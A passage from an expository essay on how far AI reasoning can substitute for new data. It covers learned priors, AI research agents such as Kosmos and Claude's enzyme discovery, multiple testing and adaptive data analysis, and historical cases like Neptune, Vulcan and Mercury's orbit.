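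That is the average over all the cases in which the prior is as accurate as assumed. In any single case the prior may be wrong. If the true effect lies 4 units from m, the 25 imaginary patients, who make up a quarter of the total, shift the estimate 1 unit toward m. With random scatter added, the typical error is about 1.3 units, which is larger than the 75 real patients would have given alone. The analyst would have done as well with 57 patients and no prior. With these numbers, the prior helps if it is off by less than about 3 units.

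With 975 patients, the same wrong prior moves the estimate by only 0.1 unit. So a prior has the most influence when there are few real data to correct it.

Setting t to 0.5 instead of 2 makes the prior count as much as 400 patients instead of 25, whether or not the analyst has good reason for that confidence. The confidence should come from evidence. An earlier trial of the same drug in 25 similar patients would leave an error of 10/√25 = 2 units, which matches the prior in the example, and the 25 imaginary patients would then be real people treated in that trial. A prior might rest instead on the drug's chemistry or on how similar drugs behave, but that knowledge came from observations too. Better reasoning can help a great deal in working out what such evidence implies for this drug, and this may be where greater intelligence can contribute most.

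### Priors that machines learn

People rarely write down a good prior for a complicated problem. Another way to get one is to train a machine learning model on many related problems and then give it the small dataset of interest.

TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues published in Nature in January 2025, is a neural network that predicts missing entries in tables, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient and one column per measurement. They trained it on more than 100 million artificial tables, generated from randomly chosen cause-and-effect relationships. Given a real table, it predicts the missing entries in one column within seconds, with no further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat the best existing methods even after those had been tuned for hours. It also matched the strongest earlier method while using half the rows.

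A twofold saving is large if each row is a patient, but it still depends on earlier data. TabPFN was trained only on artificial tables, and it works because they resemble real ones. Its designers knew what to imitate because people have been collecting and studying real tables for a long time. The knowledge they used is very general, something like "most columns don't matter, and simple mechanisms are common". For a table that doesn't fit these patterns, the prior would be wrong in the same way as the analyst's 4 units. TabPFN also predicts only further rows of the same kind. Given the hospital's records from the previous section, it would predict quite accurately who recovers, but it could not determine whether the drug was the reason.

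Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and determining one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes with a median error of about the width of an atom. For some proteins, many biologists now use its predictions instead of the experiments they would once have needed.

AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's structure because it had learned from measurements on other proteins. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures determined by laboratories over half a century. The program also draws on databases of more than two billion protein sequences, which contain indirect information about structure. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only alongside a matching change in the other, so positions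 that vary together across related species are probably close together. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported that accuracy drops substantially when the program can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. Their algorithm was a real advance, since rival groups had access to the same public archives and did much worse. But nobody has shown that it would have worked with a few hundred structures, and most of biology has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank.

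By contrast, large archives and good algorithms gave disappointing results when researchers used them to predict what happens when a gene is switched on or off. In a 2025 Nature Methods paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models, five of which were "foundation models" already trained on measurements from very large numbers of cells. In one test, the models were given the effects of boosting each of 100 genes singly and 62 pairs of genes together, and had to predict the effects of boosting another 62 pairs. Every model had a larger error than a simple prediction made by adding together the effects of boosting each gene in the pair on its own.

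The sum cannot capture interactions, in which two genes together do something that neither does alone, and these are what researchers hope a model will find. The deep models were no better at finding them than a rule that predicts no change. In a separate test on genes whose effects were not in the training data, none of the models consistently outperformed simple linear formulas, or even the average effect of the genes in that data.

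The same comparison offers a possible explanation. Training a linear model first on undisturbed cells helped only slightly, while training it first on the results of switching genes off in a different kind of cell helped more. Data from millions of undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together, but for reasons given in the previous section, that does not determine what happens when someone intervenes, which is what the models had to predict. Newer models may well do better, and noisy measurements may explain part of the failure. Still, all seven models had a great deal of data and computing power, and neither made up for a shortage of the relevant experiments.

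### Would a much better learner still run out of data?

People can master a job from far fewer examples than current AI systems need. If future AI matched or exceeded human efficiency at learning, the shortage of data might matter much less. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this case at length.

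The essay supposes that AI systems working inside a data centre first become better than people at AI research, then invent a learning algorithm so sample-efficient that AI needs no more examples of a job than a human apprentice does. A method developed on computer tasks might fail in the outside world, but Forethought argues that this objection confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. Similarly, human brains evolved for life on the savanna but can learn string theory.

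The data would then come quickly. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of this breakthrough. According to the essay, nobody is sure how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved so far, so its argument relies partly on other routes, such as learning on the job and training on synthetic data.

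Four months earlier, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, had argued that sample efficiency is irrelevant to most tasks because the data needed to learn them do not exist. He says the internet is full of writing about how to do things but seldom records anyone doing them, and compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself, and AI has advanced fastest there. He also doubts that AI researchers in a sealed data centre could recognise a good general learning algorithm, since they would have too few real problems to test it on. And he suspects that some data cannot be collected in advance, because customers reveal what they want only by reacting to a real product. He calls part of this a guess.

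The two essays disagree less than they first seem to. Forethought calls the gap that worries Reed a lack of "data coverage", and proposes to fill it by recording people at work. Reed thinks the data will come from using AI throughout the economy. Both believe that thinking inside a data centre would not be enough for most jobs. They disagree about whether collecting the missing records would take months or be a long, expensive process that no learning algorithm could shorten much. The answer depends partly on things that argument can't settle, such as whether companies will share what they know.

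Both are writing about how AI acquires skills, and only some of what they say applies to scientific facts. When AI learns accounting, thousands of accountants already know how to do it and can be filmed. Human apprentices learn it from a few years of examples, so any learner that needs more has room to improve. But nobody yet knows the ten-year survival rate of patients on a new drug, so there is no expert to film, and no human has ever learned such a number from fewer patients than the information bound requires. Better learning algorithms would still help scientists find a faint pattern in thousands of measurements, as in the gene example, or choose the next experiment. Reed's point about missing data applies to science largely unchanged, but Forethought's reply applies only where someone can collect the missing records in a few months.

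François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, has long measured intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. In March 2026 posts quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, he wrote: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is already nearly round. Chollet thinks clever people have not quite reached the bound. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but adds that people can get much of this from notebooks and computers.

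He is right that a bound exists, but it is much less clear that people are already close to it. The distance depends on the problem. It is zero for a plain average, but for sparse patterns among thousands of genes it may be a factor of 20 or more, and perhaps no computer can ever close that gap. A single remark about roundness cannot describe both cases, and the posts Smith quotes contain no measurement.

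Smith's own objection on Noahpinion is that people may be far from the bound in places where they have never thought to look. Linguists spent decades searching for simple rules behind human language with little success, and then AI systems learned to write fluently without anyone being able to state the rules. He suggests that other parts of the world may follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for one person to hold in mind or explain to another. A machine with an enormous working memory could use them, but a committee of human experts could not, because its members can combine what they know only through conversation.

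This seems plausible, and language is a good example. But machines learned language from trillions of words. A law with thousands of small interacting parts usually takes far more observations to pin down than a simple one does, unless the learner already knows roughly what form the law takes. So we are most likely to find Smith's cloud laws where data are already abundant. If such a law governed a bird population, an ecologist with forty annual counts could not tell it apart from noise, and neither could a machine.

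## What discoveries are waiting in data already collected?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome without seeing a patient or running an experiment. In Raynaud's, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten until the skin turns white and hurts. He based the proposal on two sets of medical papers whose authors seldom read each other's work.

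His method looks for a link between A and B in one literature and a link between B and C in another, then proposes a link between A and C that neither literature contains. For Raynaud's syndrome it went like this:

1. About 2,000 articles dealt with Raynaud's syndrome (C). Some reported that patients had unusually thick blood, platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clumped too readily, and blood vessels that tightened too easily.
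2. About 1,000 articles dealt with fish oil in the diet (A). Some reported that it thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump and made blood vessels less reactive.
3. The same properties of blood and vessels (B) appeared in both literatures, but nobody had put the two together.
4. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

The conclusion is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the first three steps. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany the syndrome without causing the attacks. Testing the conclusion required giving fish oil to patients, which researchers at Albany Medical College did in a controlled trial of 32 people, first reported in 1988. Some patients took fish oil and others took olive oil, and the researchers tested how their hands responded to cold. Among patients with no underlying disease, the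 cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 on fish oil, against 1 of the 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

Swanson counted the trial as support for his wider idea that separate but logically connected literatures can hold knowledge nobody has noticed. The trial does support that idea, but only a handful of people took part, and fish oil has not become a standard treatment. His next well-known proposal was that magnesium might prevent migraine. Of two trials published in 1996, one found fewer attacks among patients who took magnesium and the other found no benefit.

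Computers can now do much of Swanson's reading. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) rebuilt the fish oil argument semi-automatically in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, using statements that software had extracted from papers. But they knew which answer they were looking for. A medical vocabulary of 10,000 concepts contains about 50 million pairs, many of which share some intermediate concept, such as inflammation. Listing the possible links is therefore easy, but telling which few deserve a trial is much harder.

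### Faint planets in old telescope data

Old data can sometimes both suggest an answer and confirm it. NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years. A star dims slightly each time a planet passes in front of it, once per orbit. NASA's software searched for these repeated dips and kept those that stood out clearly from the noise, and people sorted real planets from false alarms, such as pairs of stars that eclipse each other.

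Christopher Shallue, an engineer at Google, and the astronomer Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network on about 15,000 signals that people had already sorted. They reported in 2018 that it classified 96% of a separate set correctly. They then searched 670 stars already known to have several planets, looking for dips in brightness weaker than those NASA's software had kept. The network picked out two new planets, Kepler-80g and Kepler-90i. Kepler-90i brought the number of known planets around its star to eight, as many as the Sun has.

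Kepler-90i dims its star by only about a hundredth of a percent, but it orbits every 14 days, so the four years of data contain about a hundred dips, and averaging them reduces the noise about tenfold. Shallue and Vanderburg used further tests on the Kepler data, along with existing telescope images, to show that an eclipsing pair of stars was a very unlikely explanation. Existing observations were enough to establish that the planet exists, but finding it took a better way to search the data, which the network had learned from thousands of earlier human judgements.

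### AI systems that read and analyse

The network could do only one job, but newer systems are meant to choose the analysis themselves. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, released one such system, Kosmos, in November 2025. A user supplies a dataset and a research goal, and many software agents then write analysis code and search papers for up to twelve hours. Their results go into a shared record that guides the next round. Edison reported that a typical run involves about 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code.

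Edison described seven findings from Kosmos. Three matched results that human teams had already reached in manuscripts Kosmos did not use during the run, and Edison counted the other four as new. One of the four came from public genetic data and suggested that people with more of the enzyme SOD2 in their blood have less scarring of the heart muscle. The argument relies on gene variants being inherited roughly at random, which reduces confounding but does not remove it. To learn whether raising SOD2 protects patients' hearts, someone would have to raise it in patients and follow them.

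Outside scientists checked about a hundred statements from Kosmos reports and judged 79% accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements from data analysis and 82% for statements about the literature, but only 58% for statements that interpreted or combined results. So the system was least reliable when its reasoning had to add something to the evidence. Edison also warned that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

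Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, works mainly from published papers. A researcher states a goal in plain language, and software agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, notes that researchers tried it on new uses for old drugs, new drug targets and antibiotic resistance, and that experts chose which proposals to test in the laboratory. Several of the chosen drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Because experts filtered the proposals first, those results are weak evidence of the quality of the rest.

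The antibiotic-resistance test involved José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes between bacteria, enter so many different species, and their experiments had led to an answer they had not yet published. Within two days the co-scientist produced five hypotheses and ranked the same answer first, that the DNA gets in by using the tails of many different viruses. Journalists later pointed out that a 2023 paper by the team, which the system had used, had already reported that this DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés replied that all the parts of the answer had been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together.

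This is Swanson's method at higher speed, and experiments were still needed to identify the right hypothesis. Penadés found the other four plausible too, and he knew which one was right because his laboratory had tested it. In mathematics, combining existing ideas can be enough. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes how Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and his colleagues found that a celebrated AI result was less novel than it first seemed, because it joined ideas from existing papers. Borrowing ideas doesn't make a proof less valid, but a biological hypothesis built the same way still has to be tested.

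### The enzyme in the DNA databases

Biologists routinely sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents and store the results in public databases. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these databases double in size every four years. Experts cannot inspect them at that rate. Genomics is therefore far from data-limited, and a good place to look for missed discoveries.

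In 2026, Yoon and his co-authors at Anthropic asked Claude, the company's AI model, to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, gathering more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, picking out about 3,500 candidate systems and cutting the list to 20. One agent flagged a group of large viruses that infect bacteria. Near the enzyme's gene, these viruses have a repeating unit of about 200 DNA letters, and beside it a gene for a protein of unknown function. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic credited the discovery to Claude in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) and described its own scientists' direction as only "high-level".

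The first check also used old data. In 2022, other researchers published measurements of the RNA in bacteria at successive stages of infection by one of these viruses, but they did not study the repeats. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's team found many short RNA molecules from the repeats in those measurements. In a new experiment, the team then put the repeat region into the bacterium *E. coli* and again detected short RNAs. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or what the virus gains from them. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 study that had already described the enzyme in one virus, together with the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic claims to be the first to recognise that this stretch consists of repeats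 and that the enzyme, the repeats and the neighbouring gene form one system.

Days after the announcement in September 2026, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre said he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 infection data. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript to Claude, and he worried that they had been used to train later models. "It is essentially the same finding," he wrote, as quoted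 in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that no established evidence shows the company used Mestre's work. The dispute affects who deserves credit and how much of the work a machine did unaided, but on either account the discovery was waiting in old data. If the two groups worked independently, both found the system by searching public records, one over several years and the other within a day. If they did not, people had still found it in those records first.

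A later Anthropic project shows roughly how much a biologist can learn from databases before laboratory work is needed. Vaults are hollow, lemon-shaped particles found by the thousand in animal cells, and nobody knows what they do. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found possible relatives of the main vault protein in bacteria, in other single-celled organisms called archaea, and in viruses. Researchers made 44 of the genes and put them into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced soluble proteins that the researchers could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles, seen under the electron microscope. A protein that fails in *E. coli* might still form vaults in its own species. Biologists had already reported similar sequences, and one outside expert, Edward Marcotte, thought the proof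 that some of them assemble was the more substantial result.

Some useful records never reach a public database. In *Scaling Science* (2026), the engineer Yuheng Ding describes chemists who used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass-spectrometry records (measurements of the masses of molecules in a sample) for unrecognised reactions, then confirmed some of them with new experiments. He also cites a model trained on one laboratory's past attempts to grow crystals, including the failures. The conditions it recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experts chose. Researchers usually leave failures out of papers, so an AI system that reads only papers learns from a biased sample of what people have tried.

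### The cost of looking often

When failures go unreported, readers also can't tell how many times people have searched the data. Scientists commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5% of the time. Someone who tests 10,000 false hypotheses at this threshold should expect about 500 apparent findings.

If 100 of 10,000 hypotheses are true and the analyst detects 80% of those, she gets 80 real findings and about 495 false ones. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0005%. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%. But with the same data, the chance of detecting a true effect falls from 80% to about 4%, so she would find about 4 of the 100. To get back to 80%, she would need about 3.7 times as many observations. For a million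 hypotheses the factor is 5, so the required sample grows slowly once she is testing thousands. Other corrections allow a fixed share of false findings and miss fewer real ones.

Kepler's designers had to solve the same problem, because trying every possible orbit for every star amounts to more than a trillion tests. They required a signal about 7 times the noise, so that chance would produce roughly one false alarm in the whole survey. Shallue and Vanderburg lowered the requirement to 5, at which pure noise should produce several false alarms per star, and relied on their network to discard them. The enzyme search was less vulnerable to false alarms, because a unit of 200 DNA letters does not recur many times by chance, however many genomes someone inspects. The danger is greatest for faint statistical differences, which most questions in medicine and ecology depend on.

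### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Corrections like Bonferroni's assume that the analyst can count the tests. In practice she looks at the data, notices something, and asks a question she would not have asked otherwise. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can mislead even an analyst who sets data aside to check her results.

*The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues, uses artificial data to show how reusing data can make a useless prediction rule look accurate. They generated 10,000 records for exploring and another 10,000 for checking, called the holdout set. Each record had 10,000 characteristics and a randomly assigned yes-or-no label, so nothing could predict the label. A simulated analyst kept the characteristics that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule.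 The rule was right about 63% of the time on the holdout set but 50% of the time on fresh data, the same as guessing.

Each chosen characteristic matched the label slightly in the holdout records by chance, and the analyst had picked it partly because of that match. Combined, the 500 chance matches looked like a discovery. Each check against the holdout set had revealed a little about the chance patterns in those records, and the analyst used that information in the next choice.

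As a remedy, Dwork and her colleagues proposed adding a little random noise to the answers. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person. If an answer barely depends on any single record, an analyst cannot easily tailor her next question to chance patterns in the sample. Dwork's group proved that these noisy answers stay close to the true values for the whole population, even when each question depends on all the earlier answers.

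The guarantee has a limit, and the limit depends on how the analyst chooses her questions. Suppose she asks k questions of the form "what fraction of patients have this property?" and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the numbers are:

| How she asks | Records needed | Questions that 10,000 records support, if τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| She fixes all questions before seeing any data | log k / τ² | More than anyone could ask |
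| Each question may depend on earlier answers, and she uses fresh records for each | k / τ² | About 100 |
| Each question may depend on earlier answers, and all answers carry added noise | √k / τ² | About 10,000 |

In principle, slower methods can answer far more adaptive questions, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast method can do much better in general than the last row. This is another case where using less data would take an infeasible amount of computing.

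Suppose the 10,000 records are a registry of patients, and human researchers use it to answer 100 questions a year. With noise added to the answers, it would last them a century. A thousand AI agents asking 100 questions each would reach ten times the limit on their first day. The registry would need about 32,000 patients to support that many questions, which would take decades if it recruits a few hundred a year. Each question uses up the same amount of the limit whoever asks it, and a faster analyst asks more questions. Cleverer questions would help, since an analyst who needs only ten uses up little of the limit.

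These are worst-case figures, and the problem seems smaller in ordinary practice. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly submit entries and see their scores on the same test data. They found little evidence that this had seriously inflated the scores. But these competitions usually had large test sets and strong patterns, while a study of 300 patients with a weak effect has much less room for error. An AI model may also have been trained on papers about a famous dataset. If someone then tests the model's hypothesis on that dataset, the test is partly circular, even if the model never accessed the data itself.

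### Same data, different conclusions

Analysts can reach different answers from the same dataset even when the question is fixed in advance. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Each team chose its own statistical model and which other factors to adjust for, such as a player's position. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates for players with dark skin ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the spread.

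An ecological version, by Elliot Gould and colleagues (2025), had 174 teams. On average, their estimates clearly indicated that blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, though individual estimates ranged from a large effect to none, and a few pointed the other way. The average estimated effect of grass cover on the number of eucalyptus seedlings was close to zero, yet about a third of the estimates were statistically significant in one direction or the other. A reader who saw only one of these analyses could easily have formed a firm but mistaken belief.

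In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Steven Wu (2026) used AI analysts in place of human teams. Each analyst received a dataset and a hypothesis and carried out a complete analysis on its own. A separate AI auditor removed analyses with faulty methods. Across three datasets, the remaining analyses still varied widely and often disagreed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. Results also changed with the language model and the role assigned in the instructions, even among analyses that passed the audit.

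Bertran and colleagues could do with little effort what had taken human teams months of coordination. A journal could ask for a hundred AI analyses of a dataset and publish the whole range, so readers could see how much a conclusion depends on one person's choices. The same tool also lets a dishonest or hopeful researcher run a hundred analyses and report only the one she likes. If all hundred analyses leave out the same unrecorded cause, they will agree on a wrong answer.

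## When can theory settle what nobody has observed?

Scientists can use a theory to calculate what they would see in places where nobody has looked. Twice in the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier concluded that an unseen planet was pulling a known planet off the path that theory predicted. He was right about Neptune, but the other planet, Vulcan, does not exist.

### Neptune and Vulcan

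William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found 17 earlier sightings in which observers had mistaken it for a star, so they could trace its path over more than a century. No single orbit fitted both the old and the new positions, even after they allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, reviews the proposed explanations: the old observations were inaccurate, a comet had hit Uranus, a thin medium was slowing it down, or it had a heavy moon. None of these matched the records. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit.

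Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravity. A planet further out would pull Uranus forward while Uranus was catching up with it, and backward once Uranus had passed. He worked out where the planet was from the pattern of errors in Uranus's predicted positions. The calculation filled about 1,300 manuscript pages, apparently all in his own hand, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). He took the planet's distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets that no theory explained. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest used the Berlin Observatory's telescope to search the place he had indicated. They found a "star" missing from their new chart, just under one degree from the predicted position, and by the next night it had moved.

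The rule gave Neptune's distance from the Sun as 38 times the Earth's, but the actual figure is about 30. Le Verrier still got the direction right because other errors in his orbit compensated for this one during the relevant decades. The English mathematician John Couch Adams independently predicted a similar position, using the same rule and much the same technique (*Towards Strong AI*, 2024). James Challis, who directed the Cambridge Observatory, recorded Neptune three times during a search that summer without recognising it.

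Le Verrier then returned to Mercury. Its perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. In 1859 he reported that it moved 38 arcseconds per century further than the pull of the known planets could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the modern figure is 43). He reasoned as he had with Uranus and proposed a planet, or a belt of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. That December a country doctor wrote to say he had seen a black dot crossing the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and announced the planet Vulcan in January 1860.

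Le Verrier calculated that Vulcan circled the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours, predicted when it would next cross the Sun's face, and adjusted the orbit when it failed to appear. Many people reported seeing bodies like Vulcan, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) cites an 1879 list of observations or supposed observations made between 1761 and 1865. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) recounts that Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that Vulcan existed. Astronomers kept looking during solar eclipses until 1908, when a team from the Lick Observatory in California that had photographed three eclipses declared the search over.

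The two calculations could not show which planet was real. Both used the same law and careful arithmetic, and the discovery of Neptune gave Le Verrier good reason to trust the method the second time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a theory yields predictions only together with background assumptions, so when a prediction fails, either may be at fault. Uranus departed from its predicted orbit because astronomers didn't know all the planets, while Mercury did so because Newton's law was inaccurate. A better reasoner in 1859 might have kept both possibilities open. They might also have noticed that a body heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have been visible during an eclipse, but someone would still have had to look to find out whether it was there.

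Old observations did rule out one rival to Vulcan. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, which would account for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The same change would shift the Moon's orbit by more than 100 arcseconds per century. In 1903 Ernest Brown, who had worked out the Moon's motion in great detail, showed that the lunar records were inconsistent with such a shift.

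### What Einstein had before the eclipse

In November 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, a theory in which mass curves space and time. He had made no new observations. His evidence came from several places:

- Different materials fall at the same rate. By 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in 20 million. In Newton's theory it is an unexplained coincidence, because the mass that resists a push happens to equal the mass that gravity pulls on. Einstein made it the foundation of his theory.
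- Experiments on light and electricity had led him in 1905 to special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, so one of the two theories had to change.
- Newton's law worked extremely well almost everywhere, so any replacement had to give nearly the same results for slow bodies in weak gravity.
- Mercury's perihelion moved 43 arcseconds per century too far.

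Einstein used Mercury to test his own drafts. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated its orbit from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. He later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. In the final theory, the extra movement per orbit, measured as an angle in radians, is

6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²))

where G is the constant of gravity, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and e measures how stretched its orbit is. Astronomers and physicists had measured every one of these for other purposes. The formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43.

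This fit is much better evidence than Vulcan's, because Le Verrier could have chosen Vulcan's mass and distance to explain an excess of 20 arcseconds or 90 just as well. Suppose that before looking, someone who believed in such a planet thought any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100 equally likely. Then finding 43 favours Einstein's theory by about 100 to 1, because his theory allowed no other number. This large gain in confidence came from a measurement more than fifty years old, and it is probably the best example of reasoning achieving what people usually expect of a new experiment.

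Astronomers used the 1919 eclipse to measure how much the Sun bends starlight, which nobody had done before. General relativity implies that light passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Treating light as particles falling under Newton's gravity gives half that, as did Einstein's 1911 calculation, which he made before working out that space is curved as well as time. An expedition set out to measure the bending at a 1914 eclipse, but war stopped it. If it had succeeded, it would have found about twice what Einstein was then predicting.

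In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe off West Africa to measure how much the Sun's gravity bent their light. The best Sobral telescope gave 1.98 arcseconds, and the Príncipe telescope gave 1.61 with a larger margin of error. A third telescope gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian figure, but its images were blurred and the astronomers gave it little weight. The eclipse results were therefore less clear than their fame suggests, though later radio measurements have confirmed Einstein's value to within a few parts in 10,000. Anyone who trusted the Mercury result would already have expected that value in 1915, but the eclipse convinced many others.

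### Three frames of a falling apple

In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple is considering general relativity by the third frame, with far less evidence than Einstein had. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. He reasons that mathematicians invent structures long before anyone needs them. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it.

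It takes at least three video frames to show acceleration, because two positions give only a speed. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple moves about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If each frame locates the apple to within half a millimetre, the three frames give the acceleration to within about 11%. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by less than one part in a billion. Even a perfect measurement could not distinguish the two theories, because the observer doesn't know the Earth's mass and could explain the difference by assuming the Earth is very slightly heavier.

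The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's essay can think of general relativity without any data, but it needs data to have grounds for believing it. This reasoner follows Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit its program needs. General relativity is therefore among its hypotheses before the webcam is switched on. Suppose the program for general relativity is 50 bits longer than a program for the rule "loose objects speed up downwards at a constant rate". General relativity then starts out about a million billion times less likely, and the three frames don't change that ratio because both hypotheses fit them equally well.

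In his reply, titotal argues that a webcam could even mislead its owner about Newton's law of gravity. Two apples falling side by side accelerate downwards together without visibly approaching each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against the idea that masses attract. To keep the idea, they would have to posit an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away.

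The apples do attract each other, but so weakly that even alone in empty space, starting half a metre apart, they would take more than a day to meet. (titotal's figure is five days, because of the same arithmetic slip that affects his other numbers for the apples. He also gives Mercury's unexplained movement as 38 arcseconds per century, which was Le Verrier's figure, instead of 43.)

One of several online commenters who have defended Yudkowsky argued that Newton's theory should not be treated as the default. To a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as flat geometry, Einstein's equations might be as short as Newton's or shorter, so the 50-bit penalty above could shrink to nothing. This is a fair point about the two theories, but the rule that things speed up downwards is shorter than either and accounts for the whole video.

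Others pointed out that a picture contains much more than a falling object. Shadows show where the light comes from, colours carry some information about the light itself, and the study of light led physicists to relativity. Critics answered that a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, far too few to recover its spectrum.

A more interesting defence starts from the fact that apples exist. Under Newton's mechanics and classical electricity alone, atoms would collapse, so neither apples nor the people filming them could exist. A reasoner able to work out which simple laws permit apples could rule out many candidate laws without measuring anything. But it would already have to know that the red patch on the screen was a solid object made of atoms, and it would have to calculate the consequences of each candidate law all the way up to living things.

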